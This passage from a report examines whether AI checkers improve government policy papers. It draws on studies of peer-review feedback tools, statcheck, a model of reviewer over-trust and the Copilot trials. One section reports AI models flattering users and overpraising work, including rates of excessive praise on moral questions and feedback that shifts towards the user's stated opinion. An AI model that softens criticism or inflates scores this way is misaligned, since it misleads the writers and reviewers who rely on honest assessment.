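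More experienced peer reviewers were less likely to revise their reports. The reports may have needed less work, or the reviewers may have been too confident to take advice from software. Chen and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but they had no independent ratings of the reports, so they couldn't tell which was right. The difference matters for a ministry because its senior writers often handle the most important papers.

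### Writers with more at stake

Authors checking their own papers seem more willing to do substantial work. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports surveys of authors who used the tool at two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. At ICML, 31% of 733 respondents said they had run new experiments because of its comments. At STOC, one in ten of 124 respondents said it had found a significant error in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix.

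Over 90% of respondents called the feedback very or mostly helpful, although only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML thought that most or all of it was factually grounded. These authors apparently tolerated many doubtful comments to get a few good ones. They also knew their own papers well enough to tell the good comments from the doubtful ones, which a junior analyst writing about an unfamiliar policy might not be able to do. The figures are self-reported, and people who found the tool useless may have been less likely to answer.

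Unrequested feedback had a much smaller effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with about 31,000 scientific manuscripts already posted online. AI feedback increased revisions within a month by 12.55%, but the base was so low that this meant about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was larger for authors working outside English-speaking environments, who may have fewer colleagues to comment on a draft in English. Yanjiang (2026), in *When AI Whispered to Thousands of Papers*, points out that the experiment measured whether authors revised their papers, not whether the papers improved, and that a message from a person might have had the same effect.

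Writers would probably agree more often with a checker that had power over them. *GoodPoint* (2026) reports that when ICLR authors respond to human reviewers, who influence whether their papers are accepted, they most often agree and promise a revision. A ministry could similarly get writers to accept more flags by requiring them to clear every flag before submitting a paper. But writers would then also accept more wrong flags, and would have more reason to reword passages just to make correct flags disappear.

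### Whether checkers soften their criticism

Writers can respond only to the criticism they receive, and a model could withhold some criticism because of the sycophancy that Government Communications warned about.

In an early test of feedback on written work, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, first without the user's opinion of the text and then with it. The feedback consistently moved towards that opinion, although the text was the same. Developers have since replaced all five models, and sycophancy has become a recognised commercial problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) notes that OpenAI had to withdraw an update that was too agreeable.

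Some newer models still praise people too much. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave models a short contribution from an invented user, such as an engineer or a therapist, and compared the praise in the response with what the contribution deserved. They found excessive praise in 12% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% from GPT-5.4, 29% from Qwen3 30B and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

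Rates of overpraise differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Claude overpraised about 1% of answers to economics questions, which had a correct answer, but 42% of answers to moral questions, which called for judgement. GPT-5.4 overpraised 54% of answers to the moral questions. In one example, Claude told a therapist whose justification was shallow that most people would not naturally arrive at such an answer. Much of a policy paper consists of similar judgements, so a checker may criticise the two costs per home plainly but overpraise the case for a subsidy.

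These results are limited because what counts as excessive praise is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about it. A model can also praise a draft lavishly and still list every fault. No recent test appears to have measured whether a current model reports fewer faults when told that the user wrote the draft and is pleased with it, which is what a policy writer most needs to know. A department could test this by having the model check the same briefing several times with different covering notes and comparing the faults it reports.

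A test of how a checker responds to writers' notes would have to choose the notes carefully. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a model that changes its answer after a user's remark may be responding sensibly to new information. The checker should drop its questions about regulation if the writer adds that the minister has ruled it out, but its flags should stay the same if she adds that she worked on the briefing all weekend.

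#### Praise and effort

Kind wording may do little harm. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people received criticism of their work with a positive AI-written summary attached. The summary made them think the feedback was fairer, but it had no significant effect on how much effort they put into revising. People who received a low overall rating put more effort into revising.

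For a policy checker, an inflated score is therefore likely to be more dangerous than a friendly tone. A writer who sees "4 out of 5" above a list of faults may put off fixing them. There is some evidence of inflated scores in peer review. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that AI-generated reports at the following year's ICLR scored papers a full point higher on average than human reports did. The people who used AI to write their reports may already have been more lenient, so the models may not explain the whole gap.

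### Polish mistaken for quality

Flags about wording are usually the easiest to address, so a hurried writer may deal with those and leave the rest. The briefing would then read better, but its argument would be as weak as before. This could mislead a reviewer who takes good writing as a sign of careful work. That inference was fairly reasonable when clear prose took effort, but *Just Ask the Model* notes that generative AI has made polished manuscripts easier to produce.

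Several studies suggest that people can find unsound text convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that models wrote longer and more complex messages than people paid to persuade, and suggests that this may have made the models seem expert. The models became less persuasive as the experiment went on, so readers may learn to trust this style less.

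Neither result isolates the effect of wording, because the texts also differed in content. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) uses a better design for a related question. A language model rewrote arguments to be more or less emotional while keeping their meaning, and the study compared how convincing people found the two versions.

No experiment appears to have done the same for fluency in policy papers. Such an experiment would need four versions of the insulation briefing, pairing a sound or a weak argument for the subsidy with rough or polished prose. Suppose reviewers gave the sound argument 4 and the weak one 2 in rough prose, but 4 and 3.5 in polished prose. The polish would then have hidden most of the difference between the arguments.

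Rewriting a muddled paragraph clearly may show the reviewer or the writer that the argument is missing a step. This depends largely on whether the new wording makes the claim more specific or only more confident.

#### When the software does the rewriting

Many writers will ask a model to revise flagged passages for them, which can change the argument as well as the prose. Abdulhai and colleagues studied 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, which the students had revised after experts commented on them. The researchers gave three models the same essays and comments. The models changed the meaning more than the students had, even when told to correct only the grammar.

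One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. A grammar edit by a Claude model removed the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so the essay said America was not ready because the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The new sentence is fluent but makes no sense, and a writer who had asked only for a grammar check might not reread it closely enough to notice.

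Asking a model for comments rather than edits may also be better for the writer's confidence. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people whose confidence fell while writing with a model had mostly asked it to edit their text, while those who regained confidence had more often asked it to review. The study can't show which came first, since people losing confidence may be more inclined to hand over the editing.

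### Writing to satisfy the tool

Writers who use the same checker every week will learn what it flags. The Regulatory Policy Committee worried that this would teach them to game the system, but it could also teach them to write better papers. A writer who has seen three flags about unsupported figures may start adding sources before she runs the check. Writers learn from human reviewers in the same way, and New Zealand publishes its standards partly so that writers can aim for them.

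This reply works best when doing the analysis is the easiest way to satisfy the criterion. If every option must have a cost and an explanation of how the ministry calculated it, a writer can hardly pass without doing most of the analysis. But if the criterion is only that every figure has a source, she can attach whichever report looks closest. Checkers often miss claims that the cited sources do not support, so she would probably pass.

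A model may reward features that nobody put in the criteria. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave inflated scores to papers written in the style of a language model and tended to undervalue work on negative topics such as bias and limitations. If a policy checker had the same tendencies, writers could raise their scores by running the draft through a chatbot and saying less about risks. Under New Zealand's framework, papers should give frank advice about risks, so writing to score well with this checker would make them worse by the government's own standards.

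But the same study also supports the optimistic view, because papers revised in response to AI reviews improved according to human judges as well as AI ones. The human judgments matter because a higher score from the tool that gave the advice proves little. On *AiraXiv* (2026), a publishing platform with AI reviewers, resubmitted papers generally scored higher than the first versions, which its developers took as a sign that authors had used the feedback well. But the AI scores correlated only moderately (0.43) with human decisions about which papers to accept, so a paper could gain points without becoming more acceptable to people.

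A department could test whether writers are learning a sound criterion or only how to pass the checker. It would keep the drafts they write before running the checker and have experienced reviewers count the faults without seeing the flags. If writers are learning to support their claims, both the reviewers and the checker should find fewer faults in these first drafts over time. If flags fall but the reviewers find as many faults as before, the writers have learned only to avoid flags.

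## Whether errors and working time fall overall or move to review

When a writer corrects the faults that an automated checker flags, the reviewer gets a draft with fewer errors. The finished document improves only if the reviewer still finds enough of the errors that remain. The organisation saves time overall only if the reviewer saves more hours than the writer spends dealing with flags.

### Errors that still escape

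The number of errors in the finished document is:

escaped errors = (errors left + errors added) × (1 − reviewer's hit rate)

The draft that reaches the reviewer can contain both errors left from the original and new ones the writer introduced by accepting the checker's wrong flags.

In an invented example, a long briefing on an insulation subsidy contains 20 errors, and a reviewer working without software finds 60% of them.

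| Situation | Errors reaching the reviewer | Her hit rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Writer fixes 10 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Writer fixes 10, reviewer finds a smaller share | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Writer fixes 10 and adds 2 | 12 | 60% | about 5 |
| Writer fixes 10 and adds 2, reviewer finds a smaller share | 12 | 33% | 8 |

The checker halves the number of errors that get past review if the reviewer still catches 60% of them, but makes no difference if the reviewer catches only 20%. If the writer also accepts two wrong flags that add errors, the reviewer has to catch 33% for the checker to break even.

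Ten fixes is a generous assumption. A writer who used one of the best checkers but acted on its flags as rarely as ICLR's peer reviewers acted on theirs would fix only two or three errors. The benefit would then disappear if the reviewer's hit rate fell from 60% to about 54%.

A fall to 20% may mean that the remaining errors are harder to find, not that the reviewer has become careless. If the writer's ten fixes are all among the 12 errors that the reviewer would have found alone, she finds the other two and misses the same eight as before. At the other extreme, the writer's fixes include all eight errors that the reviewer would have missed, and she finds all the errors that are left.

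So the same number of fixes, followed by an equally careful review, can leave between zero and eight errors in the finished briefing. A department choosing a checker should care less about the share of all errors it finds than about whether it finds the ones the department's reviewers miss. AI reviewers of scientific papers raise some points that human reviewers miss, but nobody seems to have measured how much the errors found by checkers and human reviewers overlap in policy drafts.

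### An automated check in psychology journals

The best field evidence that automated checks can reduce published errors comes from psychology. Many psychology papers report a statistical test with a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which usually reflect the amount of data) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. For a given test, the test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a program called statcheck can recalculate it and flag any reported value that doesn't match.

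Most mismatches are probably copying or rounding mistakes. The serious ones move a p-value across 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. About one in eight psychology papers from 1985 to 2013 contained a serious mismatch that may have affected a conclusion.

*Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* began using statcheck during peer review. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024), Nuijten and Wicherts compared them with two similar journals before and after the change, using an analysis plan registered in advance. The study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistical results. Inconsistent p-values declined considerably faster in the journals that used statcheck, and so did inconsistencies that changed whether a result was significant at the 0.05 level.

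The comparison journals make this more convincing than a before-and-after count, because they should reflect any improvement across psychology. But journals were not randomly assigned to use statcheck. Editors who cared enough about errors to adopt it may have tightened other rules at the same time or attracted more careful authors. Nuijten and Wicherts call their support for the tool preliminary.

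Some of the decline may also have happened before any software ran. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews*, which used statcheck on summaries of social research, suggests that knowing about the check may influence authors. A ministry could benefit in the same way, since a writer who expects software to check the sums in her cost table may check them herself first. The benefit would then come from announcing the check, and it might fade if writers learned that nobody acted on the flags.

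Statcheck covers only a small part of a paper. According to *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, it skips tables and any result that does not follow the American Psychological Association's reporting format exactly. It also can't correctly judge p-values adjusted for multiple tests. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models*, which used statcheck, found that it misses many statistics and can misread the symbol for a common test. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024) warns that the program can wrongly label correct results, but accepts that avoiding obvious inconsistencies would be very beneficial.

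Checking p-values is close to an ideal case for early checking because a flag usually has a definite answer that the author can confirm in a minute, much like a flag on two conflicting costs per home. The study is good evidence that such errors can become less common in published work. It did not count other errors, so it doesn't show whether the journals' reviewers became better or worse at finding weak arguments.

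### Weighing time against errors

The comparison of journals also doesn't show how many hours authors and editors spent on the flags. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a way to count time and errors together. Lijo, an independent researcher who also works on AI software, prepared this October 2026 preprint with substantial help from Claude. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

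Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but leaves the two wrong figures in the brief for somebody to deal with later.

He therefore measures two quantities:

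- **Time saved** is the share of the unaided working time that people no longer spend when they use the tool.
- **Extra escaped errors** is the share of finished documents with an error when people use the tool, minus the share when they don't. An auditor who doesn't know which documents involved the tool should establish both shares.

The *break-even cost* of an error is the number of minutes a tool saves per task divided by the number of extra errors it lets through per task. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, so the break-even cost is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with.

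This avoids assigning the same value to every error. A wrong date in a routine letter might waste 15 minutes of someone's time, while a missing option that forces a ministry to repeat a consultation would waste far more than ten hours. The same tool could therefore be worth using for letters but not for Cabinet papers.

A checker may instead add time and remove errors, the opposite of the tool in this example. The calculation then gives the minimum time an average error must take up for the check to be worthwhile. Suppose that, in the invented briefing with 20 errors, the writer spends two hours on flags and the reviewer saves 40 minutes, so the check adds 80 minutes. If four fewer errors escape, the check is worthwhile as long as an average error would have taken more than 20 minutes to deal with.

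If the reviewer's hit rate falls to 20%, those 80 minutes bring no benefit. If she also saves two hours by reading less, the total time and the number of escaped errors are the same as before, and the department has only moved two hours of work from the reviewer to the writer.

#### The price of faster answers

Lijo applies his measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly.

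| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

Using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. That seems unlikely when the answer is advice to a client or a minister.

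The consultants used AI to produce the answer, so the experiment doesn't test a checker. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants in the same research were faster and produced better results. The lesson for policy work is that errors can outweigh the time saved, and an evaluation that measures only time would miss this.

### Why over-trust is faster and worse

Lijo also built a mathematical model of how long a sensible reviewer checks a draft. The reviewer weighs checking time against the chance of finding an error and the harm of missing it. Let *k* be the average time to find an error that is there, *R* the time to repair it, and *c* the harm if it is missed, all measured in minutes. The chance of finding the error in *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), so each extra minute adds less to that chance than the one before.

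Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error exceeds a threshold of *k*/(*c* − *R*). With Lijo's example values of *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is *k* × ln(error rate/threshold). In effect, the reviewer stops when the chance that an undiscovered error remains falls to 0.85%, however high it was at the start.

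If drafts get better and the reviewer knows it, she spends less time checking and lets through the same share of errors as before. The improvement saves time but doesn't reduce errors in the final documents, unless the error rate in the drafts falls below the threshold at which she can stop checking altogether.

Lijo's formulas were written for people who check AI drafts, but they apply equally to a reviewer whose drafts have been through an automated checker. Suppose the checker cuts the share of briefings with a serious error from 20% to 5% (these rates are again invented). The last column gives the average minutes per briefing, counting the reviewer's time, the repairs and 600 minutes for each error that gets past review.

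| Situation | Error rate she expects | Checking time | Briefings with an escaped error | Total cost per briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker, 20% have an error | 20% | 16 minutes | 0.85% | 23 minutes |
| Checker, 5% have an error | 5% | 9 minutes | 0.85% | 14 minutes |
| Checker, 5% have an error | 2% | 4 minutes | 2.1% | 17 minutes |

In the last row, the reviewer overestimates the checker. More errors escape than when the department had no checker, although the drafts she receives are much better. The total time is still about five and a half minutes lower than without the checker, but this leaves out the time the writer spends on the checker's flags. If the writer spends more than five and a half minutes on them for each briefing, the department has both more escaped errors and more working time than before.

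Lijo's general result is that over-trust makes people work faster but make more errors, or at best leaves speed and errors unchanged. In his example, someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true level appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. This holds when the true rate is more than ten times the threshold. Believing that the rate is ten times too high wastes less time, about seven minutes.

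#### What the model assumes

In the model, each draft has at most one important error, repairs introduce no new ones, and there are no false alarms. The reviewer decides in advance how long to check, and weighs the harm from an escaped error as if she would suffer it herself. In practice, policy reviewers often read papers with several faults, may never learn how much harm an escaped error did, and rarely know how often drafts are wrong.

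The claim that reviewers who over-trust the checker finish sooner and miss more errors holds whatever the relationship between checking time and the chance of finding an error. The claim that a constant share of errors escapes review requires the particular curve in the formula, which suits a steady search through similar figures better than a search for an option that nobody has thought of.

The comparison is also between a reviewer who trusts a tool too much and one who trusts it correctly, so it does not establish that people with a tool do worse than people without one. Lijo makes this point about the consultants, who might have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had few consequences for them.

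### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the over-trust prediction on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so his experiment provides no direct evidence about people. Sonnet reviewed short briefs written by another Claude model. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Sonnet could look up the companies' official filings one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours.

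In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it made at least one lookup in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figures remained in the finished briefs. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times the instructions assigned to checks and missed errors, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes per brief for missed errors.

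The loss came entirely from the reviewing model checking less. Across all versions of this test, the model corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that showed it was wrong. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified but checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error.

These results matter most to an organisation that wants one AI system to check another's work. A human reviewer would bring habits, worries about reputation and some knowledge of the subject, and would not usually be given instructions that state the cost of an error. Lijo tested only one reviewing model, on one kind of brief. The test also could not show whether the share of errors that escape review stays the same when drafts improve, because checking all nine figures caught every planted error.

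One result of the experiment favoured less checking. Before Lijo planted any errors, the drafting model had made none in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison on 20 sets of filings, adding the reviewer cost more than twice as much and took over three times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and neither method let an error through. The review could have been skipped, but knowing that required an audit of the drafts.

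For such an audit to give an organisation 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, it would have to cover 352 drafts of the same kind, with no errors found. At 30 papers a year, the number in New Zealand's guide for assessment panels, that would take almost 12 years.

### Time saved in drafting and spent on revisions

The closest comparison to policy work is producing an evidence review with AI. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run for two government departments in early 2024 by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy. Two junior researchers separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK, one with AI tools and the other without.

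| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time overall. Before revisions, the researcher with AI had spent 36 fewer hours. Revisions then took almost 50% longer with AI, which added nearly nine hours and offset about a quarter of that saving, so some of the work moved to a later stage.

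The AI-assisted first draft needed extra revisions because senior staff and officials thought it was weaker, with repetitive prose and findings presented in isolation. One compared it to an undergraduate essay. The tools had summarised individual studies well, but the researcher then had to connect them. A department that measured time only up to the first draft would have recorded a saving of 36%.

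Egan and colleagues judged the two final reviews similar in quality, although each included roughly 20 studies and only four appeared in both. Nobody reports how many errors either review contained. The hours cover only the two researchers' work, so they don't show whether the senior staff and officials spent longer reading the AI-assisted draft. Several of these readers were more suspicious of it because they could not be sure where its reasoning came from.

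Only one researcher worked on each side, so ordinary differences between the two could explain much of the gap. The tools, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2, are now very old. Claude 2 once missed that a study covered the UK because the paper mentioned the country only in a footnote. Newer models may need fewer corrections. The exercise also tested AI-assisted research and drafting, so a checker that reads a finished human draft could change the hours differently.

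Studies of programmers provide larger but inconclusive evidence about rework. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks, some with early-2025 AI tools and some without. They took about 19% longer with AI. Lijo reports that on the 230 tasks with the relevant records, they spent 14.9 minutes fixing their work after review when they had used AI and 9.7 minutes when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. METR's follow-up in late 2025 found that returning developers were faster with AI, though it warned that the choice of participants and tasks could distort the result.

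Review time also limits how much time an organisation can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an attempt. If an expert reviews everything, the process can be at most 3.7 times as fast as experts doing the work themselves, even if the software produces perfect work instantly. OpenAI described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts in its announcement, but that figure compares only the time taken to produce the work.

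### What the Copilot trials measured

British and Australian government bodies have run much larger trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Staff mostly used it to write, summarise and search, so the trials provide evidence on how officials spend their time with AI, but little on automated checkers.

#### The Department for Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences issued in late 2024. Staff kept a diary for a week, recording what they used Copilot for and estimating how long each task would have taken without it. 300 people returned usable diaries. From these, the evaluators estimated that Copilot saved 1.3 hours when drafting a report or briefing, after adjusting for outputs that staff did not use and tasks they would not otherwise have done.

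One recorded use of Copilot was close to automated checking. In 89 cases, staff asked it to check their own writing for grammar, tone or spelling, which saved them an average of about six minutes. These checks did not cover the substance of the text, and nobody counted the errors that Copilot found or missed.

Diary respondents also reported how much time they spent on quality assurance compared with doing the same task without Copilot. Checking took less time in 51% of cases of writing emails and 45% of cases of checking one's own writing. It took longer in 30% of cases involving slides and 29% involving code. Less checking could mean that the text needed fewer corrections or that people trusted it too much, and the diary data don't show which. Some interviewees said they might not review an output thoroughly if they were not going to share it.

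The evaluators also watched 11 people do short tasks, with or without Copilot. An analyst then scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7:30 | 7:43 |
| Making a slide | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
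| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |

Each figure is an average of only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain any of them. The figures are still valuable because an independent scorer judged the work. In the diaries, people thought Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but those observed using it took longer and produced less accurate results. Copilot users made slides almost eight minutes faster, but someone would have had to correct the slides.

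The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings from Copilot had increased productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the productivity of those who had it. In the diaries, 22% of respondents said they had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact.

#### The other trials

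The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 staff without licences. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks and raised perceived quality by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. Nobody independently measured the quality of the documents. The comparison group is an improvement on the earlier trial, but people volunteered or were nominated for licences, and the evaluators had no measurements from before the trial. They adjusted for differences such as job role and enthusiasm for AI, but accepted that some bias probably remained.

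In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity* reports that 69% of respondents thought Copilot made them faster and 61% thought it improved their work. Many participants checked its output for invented information, sometimes by reading a whole document, and said this significantly reduced the time they saved. The output also almost always needed editing.

However, only 3% of respondents said Copilot added time to preparing a first draft, and the highest figure for any task was 7%, for slides. By respondents' own account, then, verification seems to have used up part of the time saved for many people and all of it for only a few. The effect on the people who received the drafts is less clear, because the agency did not measure how long managers spent reviewing the work, though about 65% of managers thought Copilot had improved their teams' quality and efficiency.

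#### Criticism of this evidence

In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI, criticised the evidence behind claims about AI and public-sector productivity. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports the Institute's warning that a single estimate can influence decisions about billions in spending and the work of thousands of civil servants. The Institute found that most studies concentrate on time or money saved and neglect the quality of public services. It also objected to selective use of positive findings, industry influence on research and a lack of long-term studies of AI use.

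It calls for researchers to track error rates and service quality as well as time, and to report where AI hinders work as well as where it helps. The Copilot evaluations acknowledge many of their limits, but the criticism applies to how others use them. A minister who hears the figure "19 minutes a day" may not hear that it comes from a survey, or that it doesn't measure how many errors reached the next reader.

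A department could get a more useful answer by randomly choosing which briefings go through a checker. The department would record the time that writers, colleagues and managers spend on every briefing, then have someone audit the finished briefings without knowing which ones the software had checked. New Zealand agencies could add an error count to their yearly scoring of papers. A sample of 30 would reveal only a large difference, so several agencies would probably have to pool their results.

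## Ways of arranging review so that an automated check adds to it

A department that has bought a checker has to decide when reviewers see its flags, what the flags look like and who searches for the errors it misses. Researchers have tested few of these arrangements on people reviewing documents, and apparently none on people reviewing policy papers. Most of the evidence comes from simpler tasks with a single right answer.

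### Reading the draft before seeing the flags

The automated check's flags can draw a reviewer's attention away from everything else in a draft. To prevent this, a department can withhold them until she has recorded her own comments. For example, she reads a briefing on insulation, lists its faults and saves the list so that she can no longer edit it. She then opens the flags and may add comments, or withdraw some of her earlier ones if she gives a reason.

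A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early experiment in which 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to replace.

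| | No AI | AI suggestion shown immediately | AI suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. But they made no real difference overall, which implies that people did slightly worse with them when the AI was right. The three steps did about equally well, so the results don't show that deciding first works better than the other two. A department might get some of the benefit by only delaying the flags.

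Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people see the automated assessment before or after making their own judgement. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend.

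In the first experiment, 150 members of the public judged three fictional defendants from witness statements, and the AI's assessment of the third defendant was wrong. Across both experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgement than when they saw them afterwards. A form that shows a policy reviewer the checker's verdict beside a "confirm" button would also present the verdict before the reviewer has made a judgement.

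The order also matters when people read longer text. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read user reviews and an AI summary of them. The summary influenced their ratings more when they read it first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Forming an opinion of a product is very different from finding errors, but the result suggests that a reviewer should read the briefing before any automated summary of its faults.

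#### Where deciding first did not help

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested the idea on written work. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions about topics like leave and travel, using the company's policies and an AI-written answer. Half of the AI answers were wrong. About a third of the employees had to write their own answer first on half of their tasks.

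Wrong AI answers made the employees' final answers worse, and writing first did not reliably prevent this. But the test was small, and employees used the AI's text in only 13% of the cases where it was wrong, so there was little over-reliance to prevent.

It also found that some employees kept the AI's wrong text and added the right answer to it, a failure that a multiple-choice task can't show. In one reply, an employee told a colleague that he could use the company credit card for a private hotel booking, and then that he should pay with his own card. Similarly, a policy reviewer could paste every flag under her own sound comments and leave the writer to sort out the contradictions.

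Other results are mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022) cites a study by Green and Chen in which recording a prediction first brought only marginal gains, and warns that experts with settled ways of working may react differently from online workers. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites a study that found no difference in accuracy between deciding before and after seeing the AI's advice, although people were more likely to revise their answers when they had decided first. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

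Reading a briefing before seeing the checker's flags is still a sensible precaution, because a reviewer's judgement of it is a list of faults, not a single answer. If she saves her list before she sees the flags, a missing flag can't make her overlook an error on that first reading. But she may read less carefully because she knows the flags are coming, and if the writer has already fixed the flagged errors, the draft she reads will still be unusually clean. She also has to read the whole briefing, so the checker can't shorten that reading.

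The ICLR feedback tool that Chen and colleagues studied also ran after the peer reviewers, but it commented on their reports and did not review the papers. Its trial therefore doesn't show whether having people review before the automated check helps them find errors.

#### A planned trial with 50 students

*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned randomised trial of AI feedback given after a first review, which has no results yet. The trial would recruit 50 students from one laboratory, each of whom would review four of ten manuscripts. Every student would complete and lock a first review without AI. Half would then reconsider the paper with AI feedback, and the other half would spend the same time reconsidering it unaided.

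Experts would first agree on a list of each manuscript's major problems. The main measure would be the share of these problems that students find. The researchers would also count serious criticisms that are wrong, and problems that a student correctly identified in the first review but dropped or weakened in the second without good reason. Because the first review is locked, they could tell these reversals apart from problems the student never noticed.

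The trial sensibly gives both groups the same time, since a second reading alone might find more errors. But students in both groups lock a first review, so the trial can't show whether locking it helps. Testing that would require a third group who see the feedback from the start. In August 2026 the researchers had neither ethics approval nor any recruits, and no results appear to have been published since. Even a clear result would come from students reviewing papers about AI in research, and Yao and colleagues say that a pilot of this size cannot establish safety.

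### Questions and passages without a score

A score of 4 out of 5, or a note that a briefing has passed, gives a busy reviewer a reason to stop reading. The checker's output could instead quote the relevant passages and include a question, such as "Page 3 gives the cost per home as $4,200 and the annex gives $2,400. Which is right?" The reviewer then has to look at the evidence before deciding.

In the rough feedback format for the planned student trial, each item would identify one problem and give its location, possible consequence, supporting evidence and uncertainty. The feedback would not include an overall score or a recommendation to accept or reject the paper.

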